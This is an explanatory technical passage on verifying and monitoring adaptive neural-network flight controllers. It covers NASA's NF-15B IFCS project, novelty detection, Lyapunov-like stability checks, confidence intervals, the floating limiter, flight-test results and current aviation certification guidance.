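A fallback can protect against a network's errors whether or not the network is frozen, but much of the other evidence comes from tests before release. If the network learns in use, its weights after $t$ updates, $\theta_t$, differ from the tested weights, $\theta_0$, so the failure rate and the monitor's detection rate measured with $h_{\theta_0}$ may not apply to $h_{\theta_t}$. Engineers therefore have to monitor the learning as well as the inputs and outputs.

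### How a network can forget a safe response

Learning could undo a tested response even in the one-neuron emergency brake, which should engage only if the reading is high ($r = 1$) and the override is off ($o = 1$). The brake engages if $s = w_1 r + w_2 o + b$ is positive, and it starts with the correct values $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$ and $b = -1.5$. If nobody uses the override for months, $o$ is always 1, and $w_2$ and $b$ affect the output only through their sum, which is −0.5.

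Many learning rules also shrink the weights wherever this does not increase the error. Such a rule would gradually move both $w_2$ and $b$ to −0.25. The brake would behave exactly as before in everyday use, so checking recent outputs would not reveal the change. But when someone turns the override on and the reading is high, $s = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and the brake engages anyway. Kurd and Kelly's criterion G3, that further learning must not spoil a good response, is meant to exclude this failure.

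Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, warn of several other failures, including learning from noise, unlimited growth and adaptation that comes too late. Each failure needs its own check:

| Failure | How it can arise | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a safe response | Recent data contain no examples of the situation | Outputs on a stored set of test inputs |
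| Unstable adaptation | Each update overcorrects the last | Whether the learning error shrinks |
| Slow adaptation | The updates are too small for a sudden change | Time since the change and the remaining error |
| Growth beyond the computer's limits | The network adds units as it learns | Number of units, memory and running time |
| Learning from faulty data | A sensor is noisy or broken | Novelty of the inputs, sensor health |
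| Drift | The network keeps adjusting when there is nothing useful to learn | Changes in the weights during steady operation |

### What the network on NASA's F-15 learned

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a modified F-15 fighter, was designed to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the example of a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. If one jams, a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching effect and also rolls the aircraft. Engineers cannot prepare settings for every kind of damage, so they wanted a network that would learn a correction in flight.

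The project had two designs. In the first, a frozen network supplied numbers that describe how the healthy aircraft responds, and another program estimated the same numbers from the current flight. A second network, called a Dynamic Cell Structure, learned the differences and could add units as it did so. In the second design, three small networks for pitch, roll and yaw added corrections to a conventional controller's commands. They had 23 weights in total and adjusted them up to 80 times a second:

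$$\Delta W = -G\,\big(U B + L\,|U|\,W\big)\,\Delta t$$

Here $U$ measures the gap between the desired and actual response, $B$ contains the network's inputs, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $L$ pulls the weights towards zero to limit their growth.

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman's (2002) guide for the project, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, mainly covers the frozen network. For the learning network, they recommend testing worst-case running time, memory use and the time needed to adapt, and they acknowledge that research on verifying it was still under way.

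### Detecting novel inputs

Support vector data description is a one-class classifier, which means that it needs only examples of normal flight. It finds the smallest sphere that contains these examples. If the sphere has centre $a$ and radius $R$, a new input $z$ counts as normal if

$$\|z - a\|^2 \le R^2$$

A mathematical transformation of the data lets the boundary follow an irregular cloud of points.

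Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, tried this in an F-15 simulator. They fitted the boundary to 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight. The points included speed, altitude, angle of attack and three of the differences that the network learns. They then simulated two ten-second flights with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator jammed at 3 degrees, and in the other, half of the right aileron was missing. The novelty score rose sharply at the moment of failure in both flights, and it was higher for the missing aileron. Two simulated failures show that the method can work but are far too few to establish a detection rate.

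When a network is frozen, an unfamiliar input is a reason to distrust its output. But engineers let a network learn in flight so that it can handle unfamiliar inputs, and a filter that blocked them all would stop it from learning about a jammed stabilator. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) therefore distinguishes brief disturbances from failures by how novel the data are and for how long. Its filter keeps brief disturbances away from the network and lets it learn from lasting changes. Telling the two apart takes time, and a sensor that stays broken also produces a lasting change, so engineers still need to check the sensors separately.

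### Checking that the learning is stable

The next monitor uses an idea from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Let $x$ be the distance of a system from its desired state. Engineers look for a function $V$ that is zero in the desired state and positive everywhere else nearby, and that never increases from one step to the next:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \le 0$$

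If such a function exists, a system that starts close to the desired state stays close to it. If $V$ always decreases, the system also approaches that state.

Suppose a network has a single weight that should be 10 but is 18, so $x = 8$. Each update subtracts $g$ times the error, which gives $x_{t+1} = (1-g)\,x_t$. With $V = x^2$, the change in one step is

$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) = \big((1-g)^2 - 1\big)\,x_t^2$$

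This is negative if $g$ is between 0 and 2. With $g = 0.5$, the error shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. With $g = 2.5$, it goes from 8 to −12, 18 and −27, and $V$ rises from 64 to 144 and then 324. A monitor that calculates $V$ could raise an alarm after the first bad update.

Nobody knows the right weights in flight, so Liu and colleagues constructed four "Lyapunov-like" functions that measure how well the Dynamic Cell Structure represents the data it is learning from. In the simulated flights, these functions spiked when the failure occurred. They fell back towards zero within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator jammed. They took longer to fall when half an aileron was missing.

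Engineers would expect a spike when a network starts adapting to damage, so a spike alone does not show that the learning has failed. The alarm becomes useful if the safety requirements set a time limit, such as three seconds, after which the controller stops using the network unless the values have fallen. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend defining a maximum time for adaptation. They also describe a trade-off between fast adaptation, which can cause dangerous swings, and slow adaptation, which may come too late. L1 adaptive control is meant to avoid this trade-off by separating robustness from the speed of adaptation.

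Low values of the Lyapunov-like functions show only that the network fits its data. If a sensor reports the wrong angle of attack, the network can still learn stably from the false readings.

### Confidence in each output

Some versions of the F-15 network learned from a buffer of collected data instead of one new data point at a time. The Lyapunov-like monitors do not suit this kind of learning, because they are sensitive to rapid changes by design. For buffered learning, Liu, Cukic and colleagues attach a confidence measure, called a validity index, to each output.

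Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, calculate confidence with Bayesian statistics. Their tool treats the weights as uncertain and uses the training history to estimate which values are plausible. The spread of the resulting outputs gives a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the right output should lie within

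$$h(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma$$

with a probability of 95%. In three simulations, the interval was narrow for the undamaged aircraft and much wider when a control surface jammed. It was widest when the damage brought the aircraft close to the limit of stability, and the network's output also swung widely. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a failure of the canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings. The interval widened after the failure and narrowed again as the network adapted.

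These examples show that the tool reacts plausibly, but not that its 95% figure is accurate. To check that, engineers would have to simulate many kinds of damage and count how often the right output lies inside the interval. The interval may be too narrow immediately after a failure, when the old training data no longer describe the aircraft.

### Combining the signals

A pilot cannot interpret half a dozen graphs in two seconds, so researchers have also combined the outputs of the F-15 monitors into a single measure of confidence. One method uses fuzzy rules, such as rating the risk as medium if the inputs are novel but the learning error is falling. Another uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can divide the weight of each monitor's evidence among "stable", "unstable" and "undecided".

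Combining monitors can create false confidence. If four monitors each assign 60% to "stable" and leave 40% undecided, the usual rule for combining them gives a belief of $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97%. This is justified only if the monitors provide independent evidence. If all four examine the same network in similar ways, the other three may add almost nothing to the first, and the justified figure could be close to 60%. The combined number also doesn't show what caused an alarm, so the fallback should still respond to a serious warning from any one monitor.

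### Limiting the network's commands

None of these monitors protects the aircraft if the computer that runs the network fails. On the F-15, the network ran on a single processor with no backup. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues considered the worst case to be a "hardover", a sudden and lasting command to move a control surface as far as it will go. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the learning algorithm would keep the tracking error and the weights bounded, but the proof did not cover processor faults.

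NASA therefore put the protection in the flight control computers, outside the network's processor. The first version switched the network off when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In a simulated pitch hardover, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, it did not switch the network off because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit.

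The second version, a "floating limiter", checks the network's commands instead of the aircraft's movement. It sets upper and lower bounds that slowly follow the current command. The network can change the command quickly within these bounds, but if it keeps moving the command in one direction, it reaches a bound. The limiter then restricts the command and stops the learning. If this lasts for 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the aircraft returns to conventional control. With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

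Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by inserting a hardover at every half-second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In a few cases with severe simulated failures, the limiter switched the network off almost immediately, when the pilot would have needed it most. Four of the yaw network's weights also drifted, growing throughout each test even though nothing had failed, but they stayed small and had little effect.

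### What happened in flight

In early 2006, two test pilots flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft while the controller held the left stabilator in a fixed position. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control. Without a failure, both pilots rated fine tracking at 2. These are their ratings with the simulated failure:

| Stabilator position, relative to its normal setting | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
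|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Without learning, the aircraft responded in much the same way at all three stabilator positions. Learning clearly helped in one case, with Pilot A and the stabilator at −2°. The pilot found the aircraft more responsive, and the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30%. With the same simulated failure, Pilot B experienced a roll oscillation caused by the pilot's corrections interacting with the aircraft's response. The pilots' results differed partly because the networks had learned different weights. This is direct evidence that testing a learning network with one pilot does not establish how it will behave with another.

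Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. A weight in the roll network could have compensated for this but hardly changed. To keep the networks from constantly adapting to small errors, the designers had turned off learning for errors within a "dead zone". They had set this zone to 120% of the errors in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors stayed inside it even during the oscillation. A check of whether the roll weights had settled would probably have found nothing wrong, because the dead zone had stopped the learning.

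Pilot A also learned. This pilot rated fine tracking at 5 on the first attempt with the stabilator at 0°, before any flight with the network switched on, and at 3 on a later flight with the same failure. The pilot had unconsciously started to move the stick diagonally, which can itself change what a network learns. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a later test of a failure that made the aircraft less stable in pitch, in which the network's learning improved the stability margins.

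### Three options for the assurance case

The simplest option is to forbid learning in use. The evidence gathered before release then still applies to the network in use, but the aircraft can't adapt to unforeseen damage.

A second option is to allow learning within fixed bounds. If $\Theta$ is the permitted set of weights, the developers have to show that every network in this set is safe:

$$h_\theta(x) \in S(x) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta \text{ and } x \in D$$

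Even a small network has too many possible combinations of weights to test. With only three values for each of the 23 weights in the F-15's network, there are 94 billion combinations. Developers therefore need either a mathematical proof that the commands are safe whatever the weights are, or a limiter that keeps them safe.

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues examined this option for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed adaptive techniques, and Honeywell then analysed an example flight controller against DO-178C. The analysts found that tests and reviews cannot cover all the parameter values such a controller might learn. Testers may not know the correct output for a test, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far.

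They conclude that software assurance is not enough and that the work should start with a safety case for the whole system. This case should define when learning may begin, the permitted range of each learned parameter, and how the system detects and responds to a violation. It should also show that switching adaptation on or off doesn't cause a dangerous jolt. Formal proofs and simulation would provide much of the evidence.

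The study also reports that in 2016 engineers still had no established way to group learned states so that one test could represent many, and no equivalent of code coverage for those states. For controllers that learn their settings directly, as the F-15's did in flight, it may be impossible to define safe bounds or a fallback. Returning to the conventional controller is not necessarily safe, because it may be unable to fly an aircraft with real damage. The FAA sponsored the study but did not adopt it as policy.

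The third option is to treat each update as a new release. A copy of the network learns in the background while the frozen version stays in control, and the new weights replace the old ones only after verification. This could suit gradual changes such as engine wear, but it would be too slow for a stabilator that jams in flight. It can also be expensive, because developers generally have to repeat the tests for each update unless they can show why the old results still apply.

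### What current aviation guidance allows

The draft industry standard ED-324 takes the first option. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limited the standard's first issue to non-adaptive networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and described "preventing online learning" as a way to limit risk. The committee planned to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

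EASA's 2024 concept paper focuses on supervised learning and adds some objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. The agency's first rule proposal also covers both, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Either kind of learning could happen before release or in use. But the evidence from EASA's learning assurance concerns the trained model that developers verify before release, so it does not cover the later weights of a network that keeps learning in flight. To get such a network approved, the applicant would have to go beyond EASA's process and supply a further argument about every change the network could make.

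Adding reinforcement learning to the guidance, as EASA proposed in June 2026, would not by itself change this, because developers can train a network with rewards in a simulator and freeze it before its first flight.

Both bodies also restrict how critical the function may be. Aviation's scale runs from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA initially accepts supervised learning only up to level C and unsupervised learning only at level D. A controller like the F-15's would probably exceed these limits even if its weights were frozen. Manufacturers can still collect data in flight, train a new version on the ground and verify it before installing it.
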